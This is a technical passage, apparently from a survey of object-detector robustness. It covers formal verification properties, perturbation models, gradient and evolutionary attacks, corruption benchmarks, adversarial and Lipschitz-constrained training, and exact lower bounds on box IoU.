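The benchmark's description could mean that a single candidate must work for every perturbation, or that each perturbation may have a different one. Suppose two neighbouring grid cells both detect a car, but some perturbations make the left cell miss it and others make the right cell miss it. If at least one cell still detects the car under every perturbation, the detector meets the second requirement but not the first. Liu and colleagues define their property in the second way, but to prove it they look for a single candidate that is good under every perturbation and that no bad box can suppress. This check is sound, but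 it can fail to prove that a safe detector is safe.

Formulas need the same care as wording. Raviv and colleagues write the condition that at least one detection matches an object as

$$\sum_{i}\sum_{j} \text{ReLU}(I_{ij} - \tau\, U_{ij}) \;\ge\; 0$$

where $I_{ij}$ and $U_{ij}$ are the areas of the intersection and union of detection $i$ and object $j$. A ReLU never outputs a negative number, so this holds even when the detector finds nothing. The sum has to be greater than zero. Their later definition of a match also has its inequality reversed, and labels a pair as matching when the overlap is too small. These may be slips in the text and not in the software, but a verifier that received the printed condition would prove it for any detector.

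One-to-one matching rules out false alarms, which a surviving-box property ignores. It needs a yes-or-no value for each pair, which Raviv and colleagues approximate with a steep sigmoid. They acknowledge that this makes the check incomplete. For images with several objects, they also suggest checking whether the largest IoU can fall below the threshold. A proof that it cannot would show only that the detector never loses all the objects at once.

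### Ground truth or the detector's own output

Comparing with the detector's output on the clean image needs no labels, so an engineer can run the check on any recording. But the check measures stability, and a detector can be consistently wrong. If the detector reports a ghost on the clean image, the property requires it to keep reporting that ghost when the image changes slightly. ROSAR checks only the boxes the detector found on the clean image, so it does not check objects the detector missed there.

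By the triangle inequality, if the clean box has an IoU of $a$ with the ground truth and the perturbed box has an IoU of at least $r$ with the clean box, then the perturbed box has an IoU of at least $a + r - 1$ with the ground truth. For the runway image on which Brückner and colleagues' detector had a clean IoU of 0.89, keeping an IoU of 0.5 with the clean box guarantees an IoU of only 0.39 with the runway. To guarantee 0.5, $r$ would have to be 0.61.

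If ground truth is the reference, the property already fails on any image that the detector gets wrong, even before the input is changed. Brückner and colleagues therefore draw 50 images per dataset from those that the detector handles correctly. This is standard practice, but the verified rate is then a share of the correctly handled images only. If a detector is right on 90% of images and the verified rate is 80%, the result covers 72% of all images.

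### Choosing the thresholds

The property should use the same score cut-off θ and NMS threshold η as the deployed software. In the example with boxes A and B, raising θ from 0.5 to 0.6 removes A regardless of B, because A's perturbed score is 0.55. If the deployed software used 0.6, a proof that used 0.5 would certify a box that the planner never receives.

A verifier can easily check scores and classes. The sigmoid always increases, so a score is at least 0.15 exactly when the raw output is at least about −1.73, and checking the class only requires comparing raw outputs. IoU, the intersection area $I$ divided by the union area $U$, is harder to check. Raviv and colleagues remove the division by rewriting $\text{IoU} > \tau$ as $I - \tau U > 0$. They call this a linear constraint, but the areas are still products of widths and heights, so it is not linear in the box coordinates.

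The requirements that come from hazards can be simpler than IoU. Suppose the predicted box must contain the object and be at most 10% larger in each dimension, the limits that Gauerhof and colleagues set for labels. If the predicted box runs from $l$ to $r$ horizontally and the true box from $l_G$ to $r_G$, the conditions are

$$l \le l_G, \qquad r \ge r_G, \qquad r - l \le 1.1\,(r_G - l_G)$$

and likewise vertically. All of these are linear in the corner coordinates, which is the form that verifiers for classifiers already handle, although an anchor-based detector adds a curved step between its raw offsets and the corners. A distance limit can be even shorter. For the pedestrian 30 m away in the earlier camera example, overestimating the distance by at most 1 m means placing the bottom edge at most 1.6 pixels too high. None of the six properties in the table takes this form.

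### Which changes to the image to allow

The other part of the property is the perturbation set. Here $x_j$ is one pixel value of the clean image, and each parameter has a stated range.

| Change | Formula | Free parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel noise | $x'_j = x_j + \delta_j$, with $-\epsilon \le \delta_j \le \epsilon$ | one per pixel value |
| Brightness | $x'_j = x_j + a$ | 1 |
| Contrast | $x'_j = m\,x_j$ | 1 |
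| Motion blur of fixed length and direction | $x' = (1-t)\,x + t\,(K * x)$, with $0 \le t \le 1$ | 1 |
| Camera movement | $x'(u,v) = x(T_\kappa^{-1}(u,v))$ | up to 6 |

In the blur formula, $K * x$ is the image after averaging each pixel with its neighbours along a short line. At $t = 0.5$, the formula gives an equal mix of the sharp and blurred images, which is not the same as a shorter blur. To cover several lengths or directions of movement, an engineer has to verify each one separately. In the last row, $T_\kappa$ describes how a camera movement $\kappa$ shifts points in the image.

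The number of free parameters decides whether splitting the input range is practical. Cutting a brightness range into 100 pieces gives 100 easier problems, but cutting each noise variable in half on a 52 × 52 colour image gives $2^{8112}$ problems. Kaulen and colleagues list one YOLO benchmark, cctsdb-yolo, with an effective input dimension of 2. Both tools that scored on it settled all 39 problems, proving 11 and finding counterexamples for 28, although the network's small size (about 100,000 parameters) must have helped too.

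Independent noise also prevents changes from cancelling out. Consider a filter in the first layer with weights $w_j$. The largest change in its output is

$$\epsilon \sum_j |w_j| \ \text{ for noise}, \qquad \epsilon\,\Big|\sum_j w_j\Big| \ \text{ for a brightness change of up to } \epsilon$$

An edge filter that subtracts three pixels on the left from three on the right has weights that add up to zero, so a uniform brightness change does not affect its output. Noise of up to ε per pixel can change the output by as much as 6ε. Every uniform brightness change of up to ε is also a possible noise pattern, so a proof for noise covers brightness too. But a counterexample for noise does not show that a brightness change can cause the same failure.

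Sets can also fit a particular sensor. Aubard and colleagues use noise proportional to each pixel, $(1-\epsilon)x_j \le x'_j \le (1+\epsilon)x_j$, so a black pixel stays black and dark pixels can change only slightly. Their other set imitates the dark lines that appear when waves lift the sonar out of the water. It lets each pixel in chosen rows take any value between $\epsilon x_j$ and $x_j$. Here a smaller ε allows a stronger disturbance, the reverse of its usual meaning. The lines in the real recordings are black, which corresponds to an ε near 0, but the search goes no lower than 0.6, so a row loses at most 40% of its brightness.

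### When the camera moves

Changes in noise, brightness or contrast do not move the object, so the ground-truth box stays the same. If the camera turns, the object and its correct box move in the image. With a focal length of 1000 pixels, turning the camera sideways by 1° shifts an object at the centre of the image by $1000 \tan 1° \approx 17.5$ pixels. For an object 50 pixels wide, the old and new boxes then have an IoU of 0.48. A perfect detector would therefore fail a test against the old box at τ = 0.5, while a detector whose box did not move would pass.

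The property therefore has to be $\text{IoU}(b(x'_\kappa), G(\kappa)) \ge \tau$, where both boxes depend on the camera movement κ. Calculating $G(\kappa)$ means projecting the object's outline again and drawing a new upright rectangle around it, because rotating the old rectangle does not work. For example, if the camera rolls by 5°, the box around a flat object of 100 × 10 pixels has to grow from 10 to about 19 pixels high.

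A verifier that bounds the two boxes separately could pair the prediction for 0° with the ground truth for 1°, and would reject even the perfect detector. Splitting the range into smaller pieces helps because there are few parameters. On a piece 0.1° wide, the object moves by 1.7 pixels, and the worst such pairing has an IoU of 0.93.

The pixels have to be bounded as well. Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, do this for flat scenes such as a traffic sign or a runway. Two views of the same plane are related by a homography, a 3 × 3 matrix that maps points in one image to points in the other:

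$$H = K\left(R - \tfrac{1}{d}\, t\, n^{\top}\right)K^{-1}$$

Here $K$ is the matrix of the focal length and image centre (not the blur kernel above), and $n$ and $d$ are the plane's direction and its distance from the camera. $R$ and $t$ are the camera's rotation and translation, given by three angles and three shifts. The inverse of $H$ maps each pixel of the new image to a point in the original, and the method interpolates between the pixels around that point.

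As the camera turns, the value of one pixel follows a curve. Durand and colleagues cut the range of the movement into pieces, sample the curve, and fit straight lines below and above it. These lines may fail to bound the curve between samples, so they use a limit on how fast the curve can change, called a Lipschitz constant, to calculate how far to shift each line to make it a true bound. The verifier then receives bounds that are linear in κ, and every pixel still depends on the same camera movement.

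They applied the method to classifiers, whose correct answer stays the same as the camera moves. For a network that decides whether a runway is visible, they certified 16% of test images under translations of 10 cm and 1% under rotations of 1°. For a network that reads handwritten digits, they certified 76% under sideways turns of up to 1°, 25% at 5° and none at 10°. For traffic-sign networks, they certified no images under turns of up to 5° or shifts of up to 1 m. Those experiments also had 178 timeouts, so some of the failures to certify may reflect the verifier's limits. The method assumes that nothing in the scene hides anything else as the camera moves. This assumption isn't needed when the camera only turns about its own centre, because the yaw formula also holds for scenes that are not flat.

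Habeeb, D'Souza and colleagues, in *Interval Image Abstraction for Verification of Camera-Based Autonomous Systems*, allow scenes with depth but require a complete 3D model of the scene. The camera always faces the same way, so only its three position coordinates vary. For a region of camera positions, they compute an interval image, which gives each pixel a lowest and highest value for red, green and blue that cover every view from the region. Their network chooses a direction such as left, straight or right. If the interval image allows several directions on a path that may lead to a collision, the algorithm splits the region and tries again. They report that the method works on scenes with tens of thousands of edges.

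An interval image doesn't record how pixels vary together, which is a particular problem for detection because an object can disappear. Suppose a dark post one pixel wide stands in column 10 or column 11, depending on the camera's position. In the interval image, each column can be dark or bright independently, so one of the pictures it contains has two bright columns and no post. No sound verifier could then prove that a detector always finds the post. A wider object still covers some of the same pixels in every position, as long as the movement is small.

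The MetaRoom benchmark in VNN-COMP (Kaulen et al.) incurs this loss and covers only tiny camera movements, of about 0.00001 m or 0.00025°. The task is to classify images of indoor objects, projected from a dense cloud of 3D points. Each problem gives a range for every pixel, so one movement parameter becomes 5,376 separate ranges. α,β-CROWN settled 99 of the 100 problems, proving 94 and finding counterexamples for 5. But with a focal length of 1000 pixels, a turn of 0.00025° moves the image by about 0.004 pixels, far less than ordinary vibration would. The benchmark's networks, like those of Durand and Habeeb, output no boxes, so the problem of the moving ground truth does not arise.

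### The VNN-COMP YOLO benchmark

VNN-COMP, a competition for verification tools, includes a YOLO benchmark for detectors under pixel noise. The α,β-CROWN team built it from YOLOv2, replacing the backbone, the layers that extract features from the image, with a much smaller network. The network predicts five candidate boxes for each cell of a 13 × 13 grid, 845 in total, and outputs 25 numbers for each box. The team trained it on adversarial images, which contain changes chosen to make the network fail, because this usually makes proofs easier. A problem counts as proved if at least one box still predicts the same object with a high enough score under every allowed perturbation.

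Four tools scored on the 72 problems in 2025. The rules limited each benchmark to six hours, an average of five minutes for each of these problems.

| Tool | Problems reported as proved | Share |
|---|---|---|
| NNV | 71 | 98.6% |
| α,β-CROWN | 61 | 84.7% |
| NeuralSAT | 52 | 72.2% |
| PyRAT | 40 | 55.6% |

NNV's lead calls for some caution. One of the tool's modes relies on sampling and gives only probabilistic guarantees, and Kaulen and colleagues do not say which mode produced the YOLO results. On the CIFAR-100 image-classification benchmark, NNV reported proofs for 190 of 200 problems, while α,β-CROWN proved 100 and found counterexamples for 29. When the organisers allowed for tiny rounding differences in checking counterexamples, they marked 19 of NNV's answers as wrong.

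The YOLO benchmark can't expose wrong "proved" answers, because no tool found a counterexample to any of its problems. A tool that answered "proved" every time would have scored 72 out of 72. The 61 proofs from α,β-CROWN are the safer figure, because that tool gave no wrong answers in the main track that year.

Because the property applies before NMS, a correct proof does not rule out the example where B outscores A and NMS deletes A. In that case, the network keeps a good candidate throughout, but the planner never receives it.

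## Searching for failing inputs, and retraining when they are found

Once an engineer has written the property down, the easiest next step is to search for an input that violates it, because one such input proves the property false. A search also works on networks far too large for a proof. Aubard and colleagues lacked the computing power to verify their sonar detector formally, so they instead searched for inputs that made it fail.

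### How a gradient search works, and how it can fail

The standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). It computes how the output responds to each input value, moves every value a small step in the harmful direction, and pushes back any value that has left the allowed range. Then it repeats. The two-neuron network from the first section is small enough to follow by hand:

$$f = \text{ReLU}(x_1 - 7x_2 + 6) - \text{ReLU}(5x_1 - x_2 - 7), \qquad -1 \le x_1 \le 2,\ \ -2 \le x_2 \le 1$$

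The property $f \ge 0$ fails at (2, 1), but PGD misses this violation if it starts in the middle of the range, at (0.5, −0.5), and moves each input by 0.5 per step. The second neuron outputs zero at the starting point, so the gradient is (1, −7), and the attack lowers $x_1$ and raises $x_2$. The output falls from 10 to 6, then to 2, then to 0. Both neurons then output zero and the gradient vanishes, so the attack stops.

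If the attack instead starts at (1.5, −0.5), where $f$ is also 10, both neurons are on and the gradient is (−4, −6), so the attack raises both inputs. The output falls to 5, then 2, then −1, and the input that gives −1 is the counterexample.

The first attack failed because of where it started, and the engineer could not have known this from its result. Extra starting points help, but no finite number covers the whole range. Aubard and colleagues treat a property as satisfied if PGD finds no failing input within two minutes, but acknowledge that this is not a formal guarantee.

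They also use the attack to measure how much noise each detected box tolerates. They first try a noise level of 0.04, then 0.02 if the attack succeeds or 0.06 if it fails. After five rounds, each with a step half the size of the last, they have narrowed the lowest level at which the attack succeeds to an interval 0.0025 wide. The result can only overstate the box's tolerance, because a better attack might have succeeded at a lower level.

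### What an attack tries to damage

Lébé, Prudent and colleagues (2026), in *LipSSD*, write the general problem as

$$\delta^\star \in \arg\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon} \mathcal{L}_{\text{atk}}\big(D(x+\delta),\, y\big)$$

Here $D$ is the detector, $x$ the image, $y$ the correct answer and δ the change to the image. The norm $p$ defines how the size of δ is measured. Using $p = \infty$ limits the largest change to any pixel value, while $p = 2$ limits the square root of the sum of squared changes. The changed image must also be a valid image.

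The attack objective $\mathcal{L}_{\text{atk}}$ needs useful gradients, which the detector's training loss already has. This loss adds a penalty for wrong classes to a penalty for badly placed boxes. Many detectors add a third penalty for errors in objectness, the network's estimate of whether a box contains any object. An attacker can increase the class penalty to get wrong labels or the box penalty to get misplaced boxes.

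A family of attacks introduced in *TOG* (2020) aims at particular kinds of failure. Görnhardt, Bartels and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attack and Disturbance Detection by Hadamard-Coded Output Representations*, use four of them:

- Untargeted: raise the whole detection loss.
- Vanishing: lower the loss for an empty list of objects, so that the detector learns nothing is there.
- Fabrication: raise the loss for the same empty list, so that extra objects appear.
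- Mislabelling: lower the loss for a list that gives each object its second most probable class.

These objectives all differ from the property being verified. An attack can raise the box loss a lot and still leave an IoU of 0.6, which does not violate the property if the threshold is 0.5. Aubard and colleagues avoid this by attacking the property directly, trying to push one box's score below its cut-off or change its class. But they attack only the candidate with the highest confidence. If a neighbouring candidate replaces it, the final output may still contain a good box, in which case the supposed counterexample is harmless.

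NMS causes a similar problem because gradients do not pass usefully through it, so the attacks in *AdROD* (2026), a study of defences for driving, work on the outputs before NMS. Anyone who finds a failing image this way has to run it through the complete detector before counting it as a failure.

### Random noise and optimised noise

Görnhardt and colleagues compared random and optimised changes of the same strength, which they define as the root-mean-square change per pixel value:

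$$\epsilon = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{HWC}\,\mathrm{E}\big(\|r\|_2^2\big)}$$

where $r$ is the change and $H$, $W$ and $C$ are the image's height, width and number of colour channels. They tested strengths from 0.25 to 16, apparently in brightness levels out of 255. The random changes were Gaussian noise and salt-and-pepper noise, which turns scattered pixels fully black or white. The optimised ones were the four attacks above, each with ten steps.

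On BDD100K, a large set of driving images, random noise up to strength 4 did not change a Faster R-CNN detector's average precision, and stronger noise had only a slight effect. All four attacks lowered average precision further with each increase in strength, though fabrication lowered it a little less than the others. The gap between attacks and random noise was larger on Pascal VOC, a standard set of everyday photographs. The attacks brought average precision close to zero by strength 4, while random noise had no effect at strength 2 and had only begun to lower it at strength 4.

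Random noise shifts a linear filter's output less than optimised noise does because the effects of most pixel changes cancel out. As with the earlier edge filter, the worst noise can shift the output by $\epsilon\sum_j |w_j|$, but random noise of the same root-mean-square size typically shifts it by only $\epsilon\sqrt{\sum_j w_j^2}$. For $n$ weights of equal size, the first shift is $\sqrt{n}$ times the second, so a filter covering 10,000 pixel values responds 100 times more strongly to optimised noise. A real detector is not linear, but the same cancellation protects it from random noise.

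Results for patches are similar. *Adversarial Patch Attack for Ship Detection via Localized Augmentation* (2025) reports that patches of random noise fooled YOLOv5-S, a small YOLO model, in 10.5% of cases, while optimised patches fooled it in 49.3%.

The importance of a counterexample found by optimisation depends on the requirement. Sensor noise is not chosen to make the detector fail, so an image that only a gradient search can find may never occur in service, and a guarantee from random sampling may be more relevant. But if a property must hold for every image in the perturbation set, one failing image disproves it, however unlikely that image is.

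Vanishing attacks are also hard to detect while the system is running. Görnhardt and colleagues designed their network to flag manipulated images. When set to flag 5% of clean images, it flagged only 1.7% of the vanishing attacks on Pascal VOC, fewer than flagging images at random at the same rate would have caught.

### Corruption suites

A tester can also search without gradients or access to the inside of the network by applying a fixed list of realistic degradations, each at several severities. Many such suites follow ImageNet-C, a benchmark for classifiers. According to *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (2026), its counterpart for detectors, COCO-C, applies every ImageNet-C corruption at every severity to every image in COCO, the most widely used detection dataset. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026)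 applies brightness changes, two kinds of blur, fog and Gaussian noise at three severities to 2,212 synthetic runway images from LARD. The study uses the resulting 33,180 images to test software that detects unreliable inputs.

*Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (2026) found that the mAP of three recent YOLO models and RT-DETR, a transformer-based detector, fell steadily as corruption severity increased. But averages over many corruptions hide large differences. In *AegisBench*, Vinaykumar and Kamasani (2026) tested three detectors that find missing people in drone images, using nine corruptions at three severities on two datasets. They chose each detector's score cut-off on clean images and kept it fixed, as an operator in the field would have to.

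On SARD, a dataset of staged rescue scenes, YOLOv11 detected 89.1% of people in clean images and 85.5% in the heaviest simulated rain. None of the three detectors tested detected anyone in the darkest images, either on SARD or on the second dataset, HERIDAL. Smoke and dust reduced overall contrast almost equally, but YOLOv11 detected 39.1% of people in the heaviest smoke and 5.8% in the heaviest dust, so contrast alone is a poor predictor of how hard an image is.

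These changes are much larger than those in most verification work. The mildest darkness level leaves a third of the light. With the standard encoding of brightness, that multiplies pixel values by about 0.6, so it resembles a strong contrast change with some noise and a blue tint. Even at that level, RT-DETR found none of the people in the HERIDAL images, while Faster R-CNN found 45% of them, so the people were still visible in the data.

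Vinaykumar and Kamasani also asked whether boxes move or disappear. For people that YOLOv11 found both before and after corruption on SARD, the average IoU between the two boxes never fell below 0.78, even where nearly all detections were lost. They conclude that disappearance is the main failure. The average is somewhat biased towards that conclusion, because a box whose IoU with the ground truth falls below 0.5 counts as a miss and is excluded. Still, if large drifts were common, many surviving boxes should have ended up just above that threshold. Motion blur did move boxes on HERIDAL, where the average IoU at the mildest level was 0.62 over 34 surviving boxes.

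Simulated darkness only approximates real darkness. On 300 real night images from another drone dataset, YOLOv11 found 2 of 759 people. Those images show lit city streets and differ from the training data in other ways, so darkness may not explain the whole failure.

### Metamorphic tests and guided search

Corruption suites usually need labelled images, but a metamorphic test needs only a rule that links two outputs, for example that light rain should not change the list of detected objects. The tester runs the detector on the original and changed images and compares the results. *TigAug* (2025) applies such rules to traffic-light detectors. Weather and camera effects should leave the detections unchanged, while repainting a red light as green should change only the label. *SETA* (2026) uses similar rules for a railway detector and combines several with a logical "and".

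The hard part is deciding how much change to tolerate. *TigAug* uses mAP for the comparison because small shifts of a box have little effect on it. But a small shift may be the failure that matters in a system that uses the bottom edge of the box to compute distance.

*Search-based Robustness Testing of Laptop Refurbishing Robotic Software* (Isaku, Sartaj and colleagues, 2026) combines a metamorphic test with a guided search. It tests YOLOv11 models that a robot uses to find screws when taking old laptops apart. Each test image has one soft-edged coloured blotch, described by seven numbers: the two coordinates of its centre, its radius, its softness and the shift in each of the three colours, up to 48 levels out of 255. An evolutionary algorithm starts with 40 random blotches and repeatedly recombines and alters the best ones, searching for small, faint blotches that lower the confidence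 and the IoU. Each run tries 20,000 blotches per image, the same number as the random search used for comparison.

| Training data | Failures, guided search | Failures, random search | Box shifts among non-failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screws only | 26.3% | 9.9% | 10.5% |
| Screws and non-screws | 23.3% | 6.4% | 17.5% |
| With screw fixtures added | 10.4% | 1.5% | 0.02% |

A failure here is a missed, misplaced or mislabelled screw, or conflicting boxes for the same screw. The last column, from the metamorphic test, gives the share of the remaining images in which the IoU with the ground truth changed by more than 0.05, although the detection still counted as correct. In one example, the IoU fell from 0.92 to 0.78.

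The percentages aren't failure probabilities, because the search keeps a range of compromises between harm and faintness. Some of the final blotches are too weak to have any effect, and others are worse than anything a workshop lamp would produce. The images also came from the detectors' own training data. On 25 new images, the guided search made the three models fail in 42.9%, 37.3% and 15.2% of cases. The comparison does show that random testing can badly understate a weakness. A tester who had seen only the third model's 1.5% failure rate under random testing would have thought it nearly immune.

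The most common failure also varied, from wrong labels in the first two models to misplaced boxes in the third. Even when a robot has found the right screw, a misplaced box can make it aim its screwdriver at the wrong spot and damage the laptop.

### Retraining on the failures

The obvious repair is to train on the images that broke the detector. Adversarial training does this continuously:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathrm{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} \mathcal{L}_{\text{det}}\big(D_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)\Big]$$

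The inner maximization is an attack on the current network, and the outer minimization adjusts the weights θ to reduce the resulting loss. Training is slow because each step includes an attack. The attack finds only an approximate maximum, so a low loss at the end of training does not prove that the network is robust. Certified training replaces the attack with interval bounds, to make the trained network easier to verify.

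Lébé and colleagues trained SSD on Pascal VOC in this way, using attacks on the class and box losses. Training raised mAP at an IoU threshold of 0.5 (mAP@50) from 0.9 to 33.1 under a vanishing attack, but lowered it from 78.7 to 64.1 on clean images.

Aubard and colleagues use a simpler scheme for sonar. They attack the original detector, save the images that break it, and continue training on those. They collected 1,017 images with pixel noise and 1,462 with dark lines. After 15 passes through the noise images, the median noise level that broke a box rose from 0.0073 to 0.0137. For a pixel with a brightness of 200, that is a change of about 2.7 levels instead of 1.5. Training on the dark lines raised the median loss of brightness that the detector could tolerate in a row from 4.6% to 6.4%, which is still far less than the loss in the black lines of real recordings.

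The retrained detector also found fewer walls. On clean recordings, the share it found fell from 82% to 54% after the pixel-noise training, while false alarms fell from 76 to 15. In stormy conditions, the share fell from 74% to 53%, and false alarms from 143 to 32. The team interprets the drop in false alarms as a sign of more reliable detections. For a vehicle that has to avoid the walls, fewer false alarms would not make up for missing almost half of them. Average precision on the clean recordings rose slightly, from 0.64 to 0.68, so a lower score cut-off might recover some of the missed walls.

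The lost detections also cast doubt on the gain in robustness. The noise measurement covers only boxes that the detector reports on the unchanged image. If retraining removes the weakest boxes from the output, the median rises even if no box has become harder to break. Comparing the same walls before and after retraining would show whether the gain is real.

Training on one kind of failure may not help with another. In *AdROD*, a detector trained against patches on stop signs did better against a new type of patch on stop signs than one trained against patches on people. Vinaykumar and Kamasani retrained their three detectors on images at the two milder darkness levels. At the darkest level, which was not in the training images, the share of people found rose from zero to 12.1% for Faster R-CNN, 5.9% for RT-DETR and 18.8% for YOLOv11. After retraining, YOLOv11 found 4 of the 759 people in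 the real night images, up from 2. RT-DETR became worse under most of the other corruptions, by 4.3 percentage points on average.

### Limiting what each layer can do

LipSSD, the detector built by Lébé and colleagues, does not depend on examples of attacks. It limits how much the network can amplify any change. A function $g$ is $L$-Lipschitz if

$$\|g(x+\delta) - g(x)\|_2 \;\le\; L\,\|\delta\|_2$$

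for all inputs and changes. When layers follow one another, their constants multiply, so the constant of the whole chain is at most $l_1 l_2 \cdots l_n$. Twenty layers that can each double a change could amplify it about a million times. Twenty layers with a constant of 1 cannot amplify it at all.

The constant of a convolutional layer is its largest singular value, the greatest factor by which it can stretch an input. Dividing the weights by that value brings the constant down to 1, but it also leaves other directions shrunk, and the training signal fades as it passes through many such layers. LipSSD instead moves all the singular values towards 1 by repeating the step

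$$M_{t+1} = \tfrac{3}{2}M_t - \tfrac{1}{2}M_t M_t^{\top} M_t$$

on the weight matrix $M$. A singular value of 0.5 becomes 0.69, then 0.87, then 0.98. The team also replaces ReLU with GroupSort, which sorts values within small groups and so doesn't discard any.

With such a limit, if the right class's score leads another's by a margin $m$, no input change smaller than $m/(\sqrt{2}\,L)$ can reverse their order. A setting in the training loss controls how strongly training favors wide margins, but favoring them more reduces accuracy somewhat. A second version, SLipSSD, rescales the layers, which loosens the limit and improves accuracy on clean Pascal VOC images.

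The table gives mAP@50 on clean images and under three attacks. The attack size, measured with $p = 2$, is $\varepsilon = 3$ for Pascal VOC and $\varepsilon = 1$ for LARD and the driving dataset KITTI.

| Dataset | Detector | Clean | Class-loss attack | Box-loss attack | Vanishing attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal VOC | SSD | 78.7 | 1.8 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| | SLipSSD | 65.1 | 7.4 | 16.4 | 19.5 |
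| | LipSSD | 56.6 | 16.6 | 33.2 | 37.4 |
| KITTI | SSD | 79.8 | 22.9 | 27.5 | 32.7 |
| | SLipSSD | 80.0 | 53.8 | 63.8 | 76.3 |
| | LipSSD | 76.8 | 65.3 | 70.4 | 75.9 |
| LARD | SSD | 95.1 | 2.6 | 1.6 | 16.0 |
| | SLipSSD | 95.4 | 17.2 | 15.4 | 24.4 |
| | LipSSD | 94.8 | 22.4 | 20.3 | 47.7 |

On KITTI, the constraint lowers LipSSD's score on clean images by 3 points and more than doubles its score under each of these attacks. On Pascal VOC, the drop on clean images is 22 points. One reason may be that the constrained network, unlike standard detectors, cannot start from weights trained on a larger dataset.

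The LARD result is less reassuring for a landing system. LipSSD keeps its clean accuracy, but the box-loss attack still removes nearly four-fifths of it with a tiny change to the image. A colour image of 1024 × 1024 pixels has about 3.1 million values, so $\varepsilon = 1$ allows a root-mean-square change of only 0.14 brightness levels out of 255, although an attack can concentrate the change on the runway. Brightening the whole image by one level has a norm of about 7, well above this limit, so these scores do not show how the detector handles even a slight change in exposure.

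A constrained version of FCOS, a detector without anchor boxes, did better on LARD. Its score rose from 5.2 to 82.4 under the vanishing attack and from 2.2 to 37.4 under the box-loss attack, but its clean accuracy fell from 96.5 to 88.8.

Lébé and colleagues also combined SLipSSD with adversarial training on Pascal VOC and tested it with larger attacks, at $\varepsilon = 5$. It did slightly worse than an adversarially trained SSD on the two attacks used in training, for example 31.9 versus 33.3 on the box-loss attack. It did better on all four attacks not used in training. The largest gain was about 15 points, on mislabelling (53.7 versus 38.4). The gain was only 1.6 points on vanishing, the attack closest to a missed object (34.7 versus 33.1).

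LipSSD does not constrain the box-regression head, the last layers that compute the four offsets, because researchers do not yet know how well Lipschitz networks can handle regression. The features that enter this head are stable, but the head may turn a small change in them into a large shift of the box. The constraint on the class scores might one day help to prove that a box keeps its label, but Lébé and colleagues issue no certificate. Their scores under attack are upper limits that a stronger attack could lower.

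## Proving a lower bound on box overlap for small networks

Certifying robustness requires a lower bound on the IoU, a value it cannot fall below for any image in the perturbation set. An attack gives only an upper bound on robustness. Cohen and colleagues, from Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, developed VerifIoU to compute the lower bound. It handles only networks that output a single box as four edge positions, with no anchor boxes, scores or NMS.

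VerifIoU first uses an ordinary verifier to compute a lowest and a highest position for each box edge, given the image and the perturbation set. It then finds the lowest IoU among all boxes whose edges lie within those ranges. If this IoU is at least 0.5, the property holds for the whole perturbation set. If it is lower, the result is "unknown", because the ranges can include boxes that the network never outputs.

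Containment and distance limits need only these edge ranges, but IoU takes more work because it depends on all four edges at once.

### Chaining the ranges

The naive method follows the definition of IoU and computes a range for each intermediate quantity. Let $l$ and $r$ be the left and right edges of the predicted box, and $l_G$ and $r_G$ those of the ground-truth box. A line under or over a symbol marks its lowest or highest value. The width $w$ of the predicted box then has the limits

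$$\underline{w} = \max(0,\ \underline{r} - \overline{l}), \qquad \overline{w} = \overline{r} - \underline{l}$$

The part of the box that overlaps the object runs from $\max(l, l_G)$ to $\min(r, r_G)$, so its width $w_I$ has the limits

$$\underline{w_I} = \max\!\big(0,\ \min(\underline{r}, r_G) - \max(\overline{l}, l_G)\big), \qquad \overline{w_I} = \max\!\big(0,\ \min(\overline{r}, r_G) - \max(\underline{l}, l_G)\big)$$

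The heights follow in the same way. Multiplying widths by heights gives ranges for the predicted area $A$ and the shared area $I$. The union is $A_G + A - I$, where $A_G$ is the area of the ground-truth box, so the lower bound is

$$\text{IoU} \;\ge\; \frac{\underline{I}}{A_G + \overline{A} - \underline{I}}$$

Suppose the object measures 10 × 10 pixels, the clean prediction is perfect, and the verifier finds that each edge can move by up to 1 pixel in either direction. The calculation gives:

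| Quantity | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Width and height of the predicted box | 8 | 12 |
| Area of the predicted box | 64 | 144 |
| Width and height of the overlap | 8 | 10 |
| Shared area | 64 | 100 |
| Union | 64 | 180 |
| IoU | 64/180 = 0.36 | 100/64 = 1.56 |

The lower bound of 0.36 is below 0.5, so the naive method cannot show whether the IoU can actually fall below 0.5. Like IBP on the two-neuron network, the method is too pessimistic because it combines values that cannot occur together, here the shared area of an 8 × 8 box and the total area of a 12 × 12 box. The upper bound is impossible too, because it exceeds 1, the largest possible IoU.

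The formula printed by Cohen and colleagues adds the shared area in the denominator instead of subtracting it. The resulting lower bound could never exceed 1/3, even for a perfect box, so it could not certify anything at a threshold of 0.5. Their naive bound did certify images in the experiments, so the error is probably only in the text. Anyone implementing the method should derive the formula from the definition, as above.

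### Checking sixteen boxes

The exact method rests on how IoU responds when one edge moves and the other three stay still. Suppose the right edge is inside the object and moves outwards by a small distance δ. If the box has height $h$ and overlaps the object over a height $h_I$, the shared area grows by $h_I\delta$ and the union by $(h - h_I)\delta$. Both grow, so it isn't obvious that the IoU rises. Substituting $I = w_I h_I$ and $U = A_G + wh - I$ into the derivative of $I/U$ gives

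$$\frac{\partial\, \text{IoU}}{\partial r} = \frac{h_I\,\big(A_G + h\,(w - w_I)\big)}{U^2}$$

This is never negative, because the overlap cannot be wider than the box. Once the right edge passes the object's true right edge, the shared area stops growing while the union keeps growing, so the IoU falls. The other three edges behave the same way. Wherever the other edges are fixed, the IoU never falls as an edge approaches its true position and never rises as it moves away.

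A quantity that rises and then falls takes its lowest value at one end of any range. The box with the lowest IoU therefore has every edge at one end of its range, which leaves $2^4 = 16$ boxes to check. However, if the ranges allow the right edge to reach or pass the left edge, they include a box with no width, and the lower bound is 0. The same applies to the top and bottom edges. The highest possible IoU is easier to find, because it occurs when every edge is as close to its true position as its range allows.

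In the example, the 16 boxes fall into six groups:

| Predicted box | Number of boxes | Shared area | Union | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 × 8, inside the object | 1 | 64 | 100 | 0.640 |
| Short in one direction, shifted in the other | 4 | 72 | 108 | 0.667 |
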